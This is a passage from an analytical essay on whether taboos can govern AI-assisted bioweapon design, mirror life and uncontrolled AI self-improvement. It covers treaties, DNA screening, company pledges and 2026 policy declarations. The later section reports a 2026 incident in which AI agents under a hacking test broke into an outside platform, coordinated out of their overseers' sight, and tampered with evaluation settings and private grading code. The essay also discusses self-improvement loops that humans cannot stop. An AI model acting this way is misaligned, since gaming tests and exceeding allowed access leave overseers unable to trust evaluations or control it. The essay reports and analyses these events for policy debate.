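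Nixon acted alone, but the Office of the Historian notes that his announcement was meant to prepare for two treaties, the Geneva Protocol and a new convention on biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. Its members promise never to develop, make, store or acquire germs or toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. The preamble calls their use as weapons "repugnant to the conscience of mankind", which hardly anyone disputed. People already linked disease so closely with the older rule against poison that in 1921 opponents of gas had tried to discredit it by comparing its use to spreading disease.

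The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, accept regular inspections.

### The Soviet program

The Soviet Union was one of the three governments responsible for the official records of the Biological Weapons Convention, but it was secretly expanding its own biological weapons program while the convention was coming into force. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organization that officially made medicines and vaccines. By some estimates, the whole program employed as many as 60,000 people.

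In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Meselson at first found this plausible, but in the 1990s he led the team that traced the deaths to a plume of spores from the plant. Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the program. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992, though Russian officials later denied it again. Think Global Health's *Mirror Life* mentions that South Africa's government also worked on biological weapons in secret during the last years of apartheid.

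The norm against biological weapons affected what Soviet leaders would admit much more than what they did. They paraded nuclear missiles through Red Square but hid their biological weapons program in a drug company. Stigma was not the only reason for hiding it, since the Soviet government kept most military work secret and an admission could have led the Americans to restart their own program. Secrecy made the program nearly useless as a deterrent, because an enemy cannot fear a weapon it doesn't know about. Superiors also told Soviet scientists that the Americans were cheating too, an excuse that nobody would have needed for an ordinary weapon.

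### Why the convention does not settle the question

A government that used AI to develop a biological weapon would already be violating the Biological Weapons Convention, which covers development by any method. The convention also requires each member to prohibit such work by people on its territory. But it does not forbid a company with peaceful aims from building a model that would also help someone planning a biological attack, or a scientist from publishing data that someone could use to train such a model.

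Medicine needs the same tools. Knowing how a virus enters a cell helps people make a vaccine, but it could also help someone make the virus more dangerous. In 2025, researchers in California used AI to design complete viruses, an ability that is both promising and worrying. These viruses infect only bacteria, and doctors might one day use them against infections that resist antibiotics.

The tools are improving quickly. *AI and biosecurity* (2024), by researchers at Johns Hopkins, Fordham and Stanford, found that models could produce only rough versions of new bacterial genomes, which still needed laboratory tests. In *Newly created viruses are a warning*, Guerra (2026) treated AI-designed viruses as a fact and called for several layers of defense before anyone had shown that an AI-designed weapon worked.

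The negotiators of 1925 had a similar problem with industrial chemicals, and they solved it by banning only the use of gas. A ban only on use would come too late for a contagious disease, which could spread far beyond where it was released. Any new norm has to forbid an earlier step, when people's purpose may still be unclear.

### Five acts a new norm could forbid

People have proposed or practiced restraint at several stages between first questioning a chatbot and producing an organism. These restraints differ in how clearly they define what is forbidden and in who would notice a violation.

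| Act | Is there a bright line? | Who could see a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Asking an AI to design a weapon | Yes for an open request, no for a disguised one | The company running the model, or nobody if the user runs it privately |
| Releasing a model that helps | No, because help is a matter of degree | Everyone, but only after the release |
| Training on the most dangerous data | Only if experts agree on a list | The developer, or an auditor with access |
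| Skipping safeguards | Only where a standard defines them | Outsiders can see that test results are missing, but not that a company ignored them |
| Buying DNA from a seller that does not screen orders | Yes | The seller, and investigators if it keeps records |

Asking an AI to design a weapon is the closest of these to what the existing taboo forbids, since no honest user needs a finished design. But a vaccine researcher and an attacker may ask many of the same questions, so the disgrace would depend on the user's intention, which is the easiest part to hide.

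Releasing a harmful model is a public act, and it is permanent if anyone can download the model. Companies try to measure the danger by testing whether people with the model do better at relevant tasks than people with only a search engine. Someone then has to decide how much improvement is too much. Schelling's point about small nuclear weapons applies here, because no threshold stands out as the natural place to stop.

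A norm on training data could be clearer. The developers of Evo 2, a model of genomes released in 2025, left out viruses that infect people, animals and plants. Other researchers later restored some of the missing ability by training the model further. The norm would therefore have to bind everyone who adapts a model, as well as its original developers.

DNA synthesis is the most promising place to draw a clear line, because a design on a computer cannot infect anyone and most laboratories order their DNA from specialized companies. Companies that screen orders check for dangerous sequences and verify that the customer is legitimate. Two leading biologists, David Baker and George Church, suggested also storing records of all synthetic DNA in repositories "only queried in emergencies", according to the Institute for Protein Design's *David Baker and George Church call for enhanced controls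 on DNA synthesis* (2024). Those records might make a violation traceable even if the seller had missed it.

In 2025 Microsoft researchers reported that AI tools could suggest potentially dangerous sequences that sellers' screening software missed (*OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Letter to Prevent AI-Developed Biological Weapons*). The researchers helped sellers improve the software before publishing, but it still missed some sequences. Even so, "buy only from sellers who screen" is a rule that any graduate student can understand and any purchasing department can check. Biologists were recommending it long before chatbots existed, and it has little to do with AI.

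### What protein designers promised

Proteins carry out most functions in living cells, and AI now lets biologists design new ones. In October 2023, Baker's Institute for Protein Design at the University of Washington held a meeting on the risks, and the participants' statement came out on March 8, 2024. Cosmic Log's *Scientists back AI principles for biomolecular design* (2024) reported more than 90 signatories that day. The statement later had more than 170 signatories, all leaders of research teams, according to the institute's *Responsible AI in Protein Science*.

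Signatories promised to use AI for society's benefit and to avoid research likely to do more harm than good or make their tools easier to misuse, according to UW Medicine's *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development*. They also agreed to report worrying research and to buy DNA only from companies that screen. The Decoder reported that they would normally share their AI systems openly but accepted that systems with unresolved risks might need restricted access.

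Unlike the promise about DNA, the promise to avoid "overall harm" is hard to check, because scientists nearly always believe that their work does more good than harm. *Over 150 scientists commit to ensure AI safety in synthetic biology research* criticized the statement for offering many principles but little action, and suggested that it might also help the field avoid burdensome regulation. Google DeepMind's researchers, who had built the best-known system for predicting protein structures, were not among the early signatories, though the company referred GeekWire to its own AI principles.

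The movement has since put more weight on enforceable rules. A workshop in January 2025 recommended making DNA screening better able to handle AI designs, according to *Responsible Biodesign Workshop*. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic signed an open letter asking for mandatory screening and record-keeping, and a bill in the US Senate would require every seller operating in the country to screen. The letter, GEN's *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping*, concedes that the evidence on AI's present danger is "genuinely mixed" but argues that screening makes sense whatever one thinks of AI. Some sellers also want a law. They have a commercial reason, since a voluntary rule leaves companies that screen competing with cheaper ones that don't.

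### What AI companies promised

AI companies' terms of use forbid customers from seeking help with biological weapons, and the companies' models are supposed to refuse such requests. Nobody in the industry defends allowing such help, so the ban already resembles a taboo.

The companies' own rules are more conditional. In May 2024 sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and China's Zhipu AI, promised at a summit in Seoul to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training to make biological weapons. OpenAI took similar precautions with its ChatGPT agent that July.

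These policies led companies to spend money on filters and testing, but each company wrote its own thresholds and could revise them. OpenAI wrote in its 2025 policy that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The clause is sensible for a competing business, but someone who regarded such a release as taboo would not make an exception because a competitor had done it first.

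### Mirror life

The most ambitious attempt to create a new biological taboo concerns mirror bacteria, which do not exist. Many molecules in living things can take two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, and life on Earth consistently uses one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout.

Some biologists had hoped to make mirror cells. As late as 2019, the US National Science Foundation gave $4 million to one such group, and Chinese and European funders supported related work. In December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and 36 colleagues, some of whom had shared that ambition, published a warning in *Science* titled *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life*. They argued that immune systems might fail to recognize a mirror bacterium, and that the viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check could not easily attack it. It might then spread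 through many ecosystems and kill people, animals and plants. Most of the group had been skeptical of the danger at first.

Adamala and colleagues recommended that nobody create mirror organisms, even ones designed not to survive outside a laboratory, unless compelling evidence showed that the danger was not real. They wanted a ban on research aimed at creating such organisms, no funding for it, and limits on making certain complete sets of mirror components. They asked for no new restrictions on individual mirror molecules, which may make longer-lasting drugs, or on most research into synthetic cells.

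Nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a similar appeal after a meeting at Asilomar, California, in February 2025. By early 2026, several American funders had refused to support such work and UNESCO's bioethics committee had recommended a worldwide moratorium, according to *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026). Britain's main public research funder had only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that could be misused. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert in London, called a moratorium on research aimed directly at mirror life "a simple ask" and was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not imposed one.

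In 2026 the discussion moved toward governments. *Mirror Life*, from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, called for a global forum to define red lines. The Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group*, with leaders from the United States, South Africa, Europe and China, is drafting recommendations. In July, Ireland's *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea* (2026) reported that no group is known to be trying to build a mirror organism and that experts think it would take another 10 to 30 years. In November, RAND's *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026) was still explaining the basic idea to officials.

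Creating a living mirror organism is an obvious bright line, but scientists disagree about earlier steps. A mirror ribosome, a molecular machine for making mirror proteins, could simplify drug manufacturing but would also be a large step toward a mirror cell. Fady would prefer that nobody make one, but could accept one that was never put into a cell. Gérard Escher, an adviser at a Geneva science foundation, argued for a few narrow red lines instead of a sweeping framework (GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026)).

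The scientific case is also less settled than the warnings may suggest. Computer simulations indicate that few existing antibiotics would work on mirror bacteria, but the evidence on immune systems is weaker. Fady wants laboratory tests that would not require making a dangerous organism.

Mirror life has been easy to renounce, much as human cloning was. Few people worked on it, nobody was making money from it, and chemists can make mirror drugs without it. The people best able to build it were the first to campaign against it. AI tools for biology already exist, are valuable and have thousands of users, so scientists' success in stopping work on mirror cells is weak evidence that they could give up these tools.

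### Talks under the convention

Governments tried for years to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, until the United States rejected a draft in 2001. In 2022 the members set up a working group to strengthen the treaty. The group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) lists seven subjects, including compliance and verification, transparency, and new developments in science and technology. Members planned two permanent bodies, one to review scientific developments and one to promote cooperation.

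In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. But the working group's session that December ended without agreement on a final report, and members adopted only a record of their proceedings (CBW Events, *Closure of WG7, some reflections*, 2025). The group added a session in February 2026. Later that year, by CBW Events' count (2026), it had spent 50 working days on substantive issues and had 10 left. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who had presided over the 2022 conference, told colleagues on his last working day in Geneva that he was optimistic about an agreement in December (CBW Events, 2026).

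The December session opened on the 7th. In a video message, Secretary-General Guterres warned that AI was making it easier to get the means to develop biological weapons, and that the convention still had no permanent scientific body and no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026)). The group must report to a review conference in 2027.

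A scientific body could help with AI by telling members which tools had become dangerous, so that they at least argued from the same facts. UNIDIR's *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (2026) argues that any new measures must cover AI. Inspections would help less with AI. They might have exposed Biopreparat, which needed laboratories and factories, but inspectors visiting a laboratory would be unlikely to learn what someone had asked a model on a private computer.

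### Why grafting might work here

Building a new norm on the old taboo should be easier here than it was for landmines or autonomous weapons. No government defends biological weapons even in principle, and most of Allison and colleagues' American respondents strongly supported banning them. Doctors and biologists also have long-standing professional duties to avoid harm. An AI company that knowingly helped someone make a plague would have no respectable justification, whereas a company that builds military drones can say it is defending its country.

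Extending the taboo on germ warfare to AI-assisted design works well for the final step and less well for the steps before it. A scientist who releases a protein model thinks of it as medical research, and so do most of her colleagues. Telling her that it resembles germ warfare may only annoy her. Supporters of a cloning treaty had similar trouble when they tied cloned babies to embryo research, which many countries wanted to protect. Campaigners would do better to attach the old taboo to acts that few biologists want to defend, such as removing a model's safeguards against requests for weapons.

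### Terrorists and their suppliers

The disapproval of biologists will not stop an extremist who wants to kill thousands of strangers. In the early 1990s Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that included trained scientists, tried to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin. The attempts failed for technical reasons, and in 1995 the cult killed people on the Tokyo subway with sarin instead.

The usual reply is that such people depend on others who can be shamed. In *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, a RAND scientist argues that terrorists cannot do the long and expensive basic research on mirror life themselves, so "the way to stop them is to not do their work for them." A taboo can also lead a DNA company to refuse an order or a colleague to report a suspicious project. The Raëlians, for example, could not find anyone able to clone a person for them.

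History only partly supports the idea that colleagues will report dangerous work. Thousands of Soviet scientists worked on germ weapons for years before Pasechnik described the program to a foreign government. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001 came from a scientist at an army biodefense laboratory, who already had the materials. Several foreign scientists knew beforehand about He Jiankui's plan to edit babies' genes and did not alert the authorities. Colleagues are a useful safeguard only if they recognize the danger and have somewhere safe to report it, so the protein designers' duty to report matters more than their general principles.

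AI may weaken this safeguard. An attacker once needed help from experts, any of whom might object or talk. A capable model could replace some of them. A model that refuses to help restores part of the safeguard, and a company that monitors its service can restore a little more by alerting the police. Neither protection applies to a model that the attacker has downloaded and altered, so it matters a great deal whether developers feel bound not to release capable models for download. An attacker would still need suppliers of DNA and equipment.

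### Can a taboo advertise a weapon?

Warnings about weapons may give people the idea of acquiring them. In 2001 the journalist Alan Cullison bought a computer in Kabul that had belonged to al Qaeda. On it he found a 1999 memo on chemical and biological weapons by Ayman al-Zawahiri, the group's second in command. Al-Zawahiri wrote that the group became aware of these weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly saying how easily people could make them.

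The memo is a good reason to be careful about what a campaign emphasizes. Al-Zawahiri was responding to claims that the weapons were easy to make, and a campaigner can call a weapon disgraceful without making that claim. Scientists can also withhold details, as the Microsoft researchers did when they restricted access to the most sensitive parts of their work on screening. The mirror life group instead published a technical report of about 300 pages, because it believed that nobody could build the organism for at least a decade and that other scientists needed to check the argument. If the group had stayed silent, some scientists would probably have gone on trying to build mirror cells.

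### The cost to useful research

Stigma can spread from a dangerous experiment to similar but harmless work. Funders may avoid a whole field to protect their reputations, and a young scientist may not want to explain to a hiring committee why her work resembles something notorious. Ireland reports that people in biomedicine and biotechnology worry that this stigma could lead to the loss of new treatments. The RAND scientist accepts that a wide margin of safety around mirror life might block beneficial research, but thinks the danger justifies the margin.

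Most AI tools pose less extreme dangers and offer much larger benefits, so the same answer would be hard to defend for them. Supporters of restrictions reply that the rules can exempt useful work by name, as Adamala and colleagues did for mirror molecules. Christine Wormuth, head of the American nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, favors "managed access", which lets legitimate researchers use a sensitive tool that is not open to everyone (Wormuth).

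Biologists have restricted their own research before without ruining their field. In 1975 a conference at Asilomar set rules for experiments that combine DNA from different organisms. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* explains that these rules became the model for American government guidelines and influenced the safety levels that laboratories still use. Regulators relaxed many of the rules within a few years, once the experiments had proved safer than people had feared. They could do so because the rules were precautions that everyone expected to revise. A taboo would have been much harder to relax, so taboos are a poor tool for governing software whose risks change with every new model.

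## Uncontrolled AI self-improvement, 2023 to 2026

Uncontrolled AI self-improvement means AI systems making more capable AI systems without effective human direction or a way for humans to stop them. Like mirror bacteria, it does not exist yet. But some of the world's most valuable companies work on the steps toward it every day, so a taboo would have to separate the forbidden act from research that those companies have no intention of giving up.

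In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He called such a machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. AI researchers now call the process of machines designing better machines recursive self-improvement.

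### From assistance to a closed loop

AI can take part in AI research to very different degrees. The table adapts three stages from *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026) by the technology commentator Michael Parekh.

| Who does the research | What people still do | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People, with AI helping | Design the experiments and grade the results | Ordinary practice |
| AI does most of it, under supervision | Set goals, check the work and decide what to train | Partly reached at the leading companies |
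| AI designs, trains and tests its successor, and nobody directs or can stop it | Nothing effective | Nobody has reported it |

Parekh places the industry in the middle stage. In June 2026 Stan reported in *Claude writes 80% of its code, calls for AI pause* (2026) that Anthropic's model was writing four-fifths of the company's production code. Anthropic reported the same month in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers were producing eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. The amount of code is a poor measure of progress, since a company can write far more of it without learning much. METR, an independent evaluator, produced a more useful estimate in November, when it found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). METR also reported that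 month that public models succeeded about half the time on tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours.

People still chose the goals, but Anthropic said Claude could work out how to solve a loosely described engineering problem and could match skilled people at running a well-specified experiment. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, said on November 30 that AI could not yet build its successors without human intervention and understanding, but that it might in the near future.

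Companies openly pursue AI self-improvement. In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced internal goals of having an automated research "intern" by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028.

A company might also let an AI system design and train its successor with no human help, while keeping staff who could shut the process down. Anthropic's definition of recursive self-improvement, a system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", covers this case even though people could stop it. A prohibition on uncontrolled self-improvement would formally permit it, although staff who no longer understood the research would not know when to stop it.

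### What scientists and campaigners asked for

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Thousands of people signed, including Elon Musk, who announced his own AI company that July. No major laboratory stopped. Amodei still thinks a pause would have made little sense then, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he compares studying the dangers of AI on 2023 models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

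Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing in March 2024 declared that no AI system should be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". The rule also covered AI systems creating new systems of similar or greater ability. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao. Their list of red lines also included helping people to build weapons of mass destruction, so the new prohibition appeared beside one that nearly everyone already accepted.

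The word "assistance" makes the Beijing rule fairly strict. Approval could be a signature on a form, but assistance requires people to take part in the work, so the rule would forbid a fully automated loop even if its owner had authorized it and could switch it off.

The scientists could not bind anyone, and no government adopted their rule. Companies did start to treat self-improvement as a danger they should measure. In its 2025 safety policy, OpenAI listed it as one of three risks to track, alongside hacking and biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI defined the critical level partly by whether a model could produce a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustain that pace for several months. It said it would halt development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. METR's estimate for Anthropic is a speed-up of nearly two times, well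 below the fivefold speed-up in OpenAI's definition.

In September 2025, during the annual meeting of the UN General Assembly, more than 200 prominent people issued the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines with "robust enforcement mechanisms". They left governments to choose the lines but offered examples, including a ban on systems that could replicate or significantly improve themselves "without explicit human authorization". This wording dropped the Beijing scientists' requirement of human assistance, so a company whose board had approved an automated loop could claim to be complying.

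The Global Call had little visible effect. The same week, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralized control and global governance of AI. In early December 2026, less than a month before the deadline, governments had no such agreement.

The Future of Life Institute made a simpler demand in October 2025. Its Statement on Superintelligence called for a ban on developing AI that far outperforms people at nearly every mental task. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that the work was safe and controllable, and until there was "strong public buy-in". More than 100,000 people eventually signed, an unusually mixed group that included Hinton, Prince Harry, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. A taboo probably has a better chance if it is not tied to one political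 party. But the statement opposed superintelligence rather than any method of building it, so a company could automate its research and deny that it was building superintelligence. Altman announced his goal of an automated researcher about a week later.

### The autumn of 2026

Before 2026, most people who made declarations were outside the companies or had left them. That changed on September 12, 2026, when Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI, and that companies should pursue recursive self-improvement "very carefully, if at all". According to Parekh, within hours Altman, Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft endorsed the idea of slowing down, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia dissented.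 Two days after the essay appeared, Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax".

On September 29, however, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns Musk's AI company. The companies promised "robust internal controls", an "independent external auditor" and a board committee to review the auditors' reports, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding". These promises cover how the companies check themselves and don't limit what they may build. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The promises did have consequences. Reuters reported that the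 White House announced on December 3 that the companies would hire their auditors by the end of the year.

The accord's title may matter more for a taboo than its terms. On the same day, Trump signed an order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The new term refers broadly to AI, according to *AISN #83*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). A year earlier, campaigners had asked for a prohibition on superintelligence, which in official American usage would now sound like a ban on the whole AI industry. The change works much like the Eisenhower government's attempt to conventionalize nuclear weapons, though Trump was probably not thinking of the campaigners.

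In November *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published a warning that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on the subject to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay is not a policy, and nobody has shown that it slowed any Chinese laboratory, but it makes it harder for American companies to claim that China's leaders would never discuss a limit.

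On November 30 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of it. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Like "meaningful human control" over weapons, these aims are vague enough for governments to accept easily.

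Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), came out the same day. He announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, until January. As an experiment, the company would also wait 14 days after training each model that advanced the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. It would still use the new model for safety and security work during that time. The Straits Times noted that Amodei recommended the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

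Of all these declarations, Amodei's involved the clearest sacrifice by the person making it. Anthropic also began moving more than 100 additional staff from improving its models to safety and security work, according to Parekh. Critics still thought the restraint far too small. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days. The mathematician Olle Häggström had earlier compared Amodei's approach to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 kilometers an hour to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he changed the lower speed to 85.

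### Whether the July break-in changed anything

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR found in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test. According to OpenAI, five agents later ran commands on its own research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

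These agents tampered with the tests people use to judge whether a model is safe and capable, though they did not build a successor. Nobody could supervise self-improvement without reliable tests.

Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, argued in Persuasion the day after news of the incident broke that the program had simply done its job. His article, *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, said that OpenAI had disabled safeguards and told the program to pursue advanced exploitation. METR's later findings make his argument harder to accept, because OpenAI had not asked its agents to organize on a message board. Still, the agents were trying to score well on a test their developers had set, which is quite different from wanting power for its own sake.

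Amodei drew the opposite lesson. He admitted that nobody was hurt and that the damage was small, but feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He urged every leading company to act as if the break-in had happened to it. But he listed the break-in as his second reason for slowing down, after the acceleration of AI research. Stan reported that Anthropic had already called in June for a global mechanism for pausing AI, so part of the argument was older than the break-in.

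The clearest change was that companies agreed to more outside scrutiny. In September Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with access similar to employees', and the White House accord soon committed five other companies to external audits. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". California sued the company in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

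Hardly anyone in government or at the leading companies concluded that it was wrong to use large numbers of agents for AI research. The complaint was that OpenAI had been careless, and a company can take more care without giving up the practice. The break-in also had no victims people could picture, unlike the gas attack at Ghouta or the bombing of Hiroshima.

### How dangerous a loop would be

The case for a taboo starts from the premise that uncontrolled self-improvement could be catastrophic. When people notice a flaw in one of today's models, they can correct it by retraining. If each generation of AI trained the next without effective supervision, a flaw could pass from one generation to the next while the models became more capable and harder to stop.

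Kaplan doubts that runaway self-improvement is possible. He argues that nearly every process reaches a point where it cannot be improved further. A programmer can cut the time a browser takes to load a page from ten seconds to one, and then to a tenth of a second, but never below zero. Kaplan also believes that computers have no goals except those people give them, so a better system would only carry out its instructions better.

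The disagreement about speed depends on whether AI speeds up research by a larger factor than the one by which further improvements get harder to find. Suppose the next generation of AI takes T days to develop, each generation makes research s times as fast, and each further improvement is h times as hard to find as the last. Generation n then takes T(h/s)^(n−1) days. If h is smaller than s, each generation takes less time than the last, and in theory any number of them would fit into T/(1 − h/s) days. With T = 180, s = 2 and h = 1, the generations take 180, 90, 45 and 22.5 days, and so on, and all of them fit within 360 days. If h is also 2, every generation takes 180 days.

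Nobody knows the value of h. Kaplan is surely right that the series must end somewhere, since experiments take time and computing power is limited. But his browser example shows only that a ceiling exists, and a ceiling far above human ability would be little comfort. METR's estimate that AI nearly doubles the pace of research also leaves the question open, because it does not show whether the next generation will double the pace again.

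If every new model had to wait 14 days before helping to build the next, at most about 26 generations could follow one another in a year, and a 90-day wait would allow only four. The rule would slow progress little while each generation took months, but a lot if each took days. This is a fair defense of Amodei's proposal as protection against the most extreme case. It does not answer Häggström, who imagines a runaway producing a very advanced AI in six generations. Six 14-day waits total only twelve weeks, and older models could keep working during each one.

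In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it ends in superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. Choosing which research is worth doing is an open-ended task, so this gap is a reason to think that people will stay involved in AI research for longer than some companies expect, though it would offer no protection if a company removed them too early.

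### Where the line would go

A taboo also needs a clear boundary around what it forbids. In reply to the campaigner Andrea Miotti, who wants a treaty banning superintelligence, Kaplan objects that no test can distinguish a superintelligent system from current ones. He also thinks no one could separate research aimed at superintelligence from other advanced AI research.

This objection is strong against a ban on a level of ability but weaker against a ban on a process. Whether a person decided to train a new model is a matter of fact, and a company could record who decided and what they had read first. But human approval can become a formality, as it reportedly did with Lavender's targets in Gaza.

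Amodei's waiting period avoids this problem because anyone can count days. But someone must decide which models advance the frontier and which research aims at capabilities. Safety research is exempt, but work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably usually makes it more useful too. There is also no obvious length for the wait. Anthropic chose 14 days, Amodei recommended 60 to 90, and another company could defend 7.

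The most obvious line is a rule against any use of AI in AI research, but it is almost certainly too late for that. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that AI was already writing most of the code at major AI companies. The next most natural line may be the Beijing scientists' rule that people must take part in making each new system. This rule would be easier to accept because it would allow nearly everything that companies admit to doing now, but for the same reason it would restrain nobody until the danger was close.

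### Whether anyone would see a breach

Miotti suggested using satellites and other intelligence to look for large data centers. Kaplan replied that data centers have many uses, and that treating them as evidence of superintelligence is like assuming that every speedboat off South America is carrying drugs. He somewhat overstates the difficulty, since governments can also track advanced chips and power supplies. But a satellite could at best find a data center, and the company inside might be using the same computers to serve customers and to automate its research.

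Detection would therefore depend mostly on people inside the company. Amodei's embedded evaluators, who resemble the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks, could read training records, talk to staff and report incidents. So far this arrangement works only where a company agrees to it or a government can compel it, and no outside evaluator has such access to a secret military project.

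One objection is that a taboo would favor secretive developers. Companies that care about their reputations would hold back while those that could hide their work caught up. Amodei makes a version of this argument when he calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. The Soviet germ program is a reasonable precedent for this worry, since it grew while the United States was giving up its own.

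Stigma could also reduce what outsiders know. Anthropic published its figures on how much code Claude writes partly because it was proud of the speed. If automated AI research came to be seen as disgraceful, companies would have a strong motive to stop publishing such figures, and a self-improvement loop could develop with less warning.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project agrees that China matters but draws a different conclusion. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States was serious, then resume slowly if negotiations failed. His plan answers the objection only if each side can check on the other. This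 suggests that inspection should come before stigma, because a company that already has evaluators on site can't easily hide a practice once it becomes shameful.

### Who cares about disgrace

The last premise is that the main actors care enough about their standing for disapproval to restrain them. Only a handful of companies can build the most advanced models, so the choices of a few executives and the governments behind them matter more here than the tipping points that are important for treaties with a hundred or more members.

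Amodei offers some evidence that reputation matters among the companies. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to explain why to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Researchers' opinions have unusual weight because researchers are scarce.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz likes this effect but has two concerns about it in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). He worries that candidates may praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead its rivals about what recruits want. He also worries that Anthropic, by competing to be the most responsible company at the frontier, encourages others to race toward superintelligence. Recruits who reward the safest of several racing companies are not treating the race itself as shameful.

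The goal still carries prestige. The Straits Times' report on Amodei's waiting period says recursive self-improvement has long been seen as AI's "holy grail". Scientists who achieve full self-improvement would expect to be famous. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent on the day of Amodei's announcement, so investors did not obviously punish the company for restraint, though one day's trading is weak evidence.

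Trump cares what American voters think. On November 19 he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", a position that would be awkward if those voters regarded automated AI research as they regard germ warfare. Some voters are already angry about AI. Rugaber and colleagues reported that local opposition to data centers comes from both parties, and a new movement called Team Human is demanding an international agreement to slow down. But much of the anger is about other effects of AI, and a person who objects to a data center in her town may have no view on whether people or AI systems train the next model.

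### Miller and Schneider on using stigma

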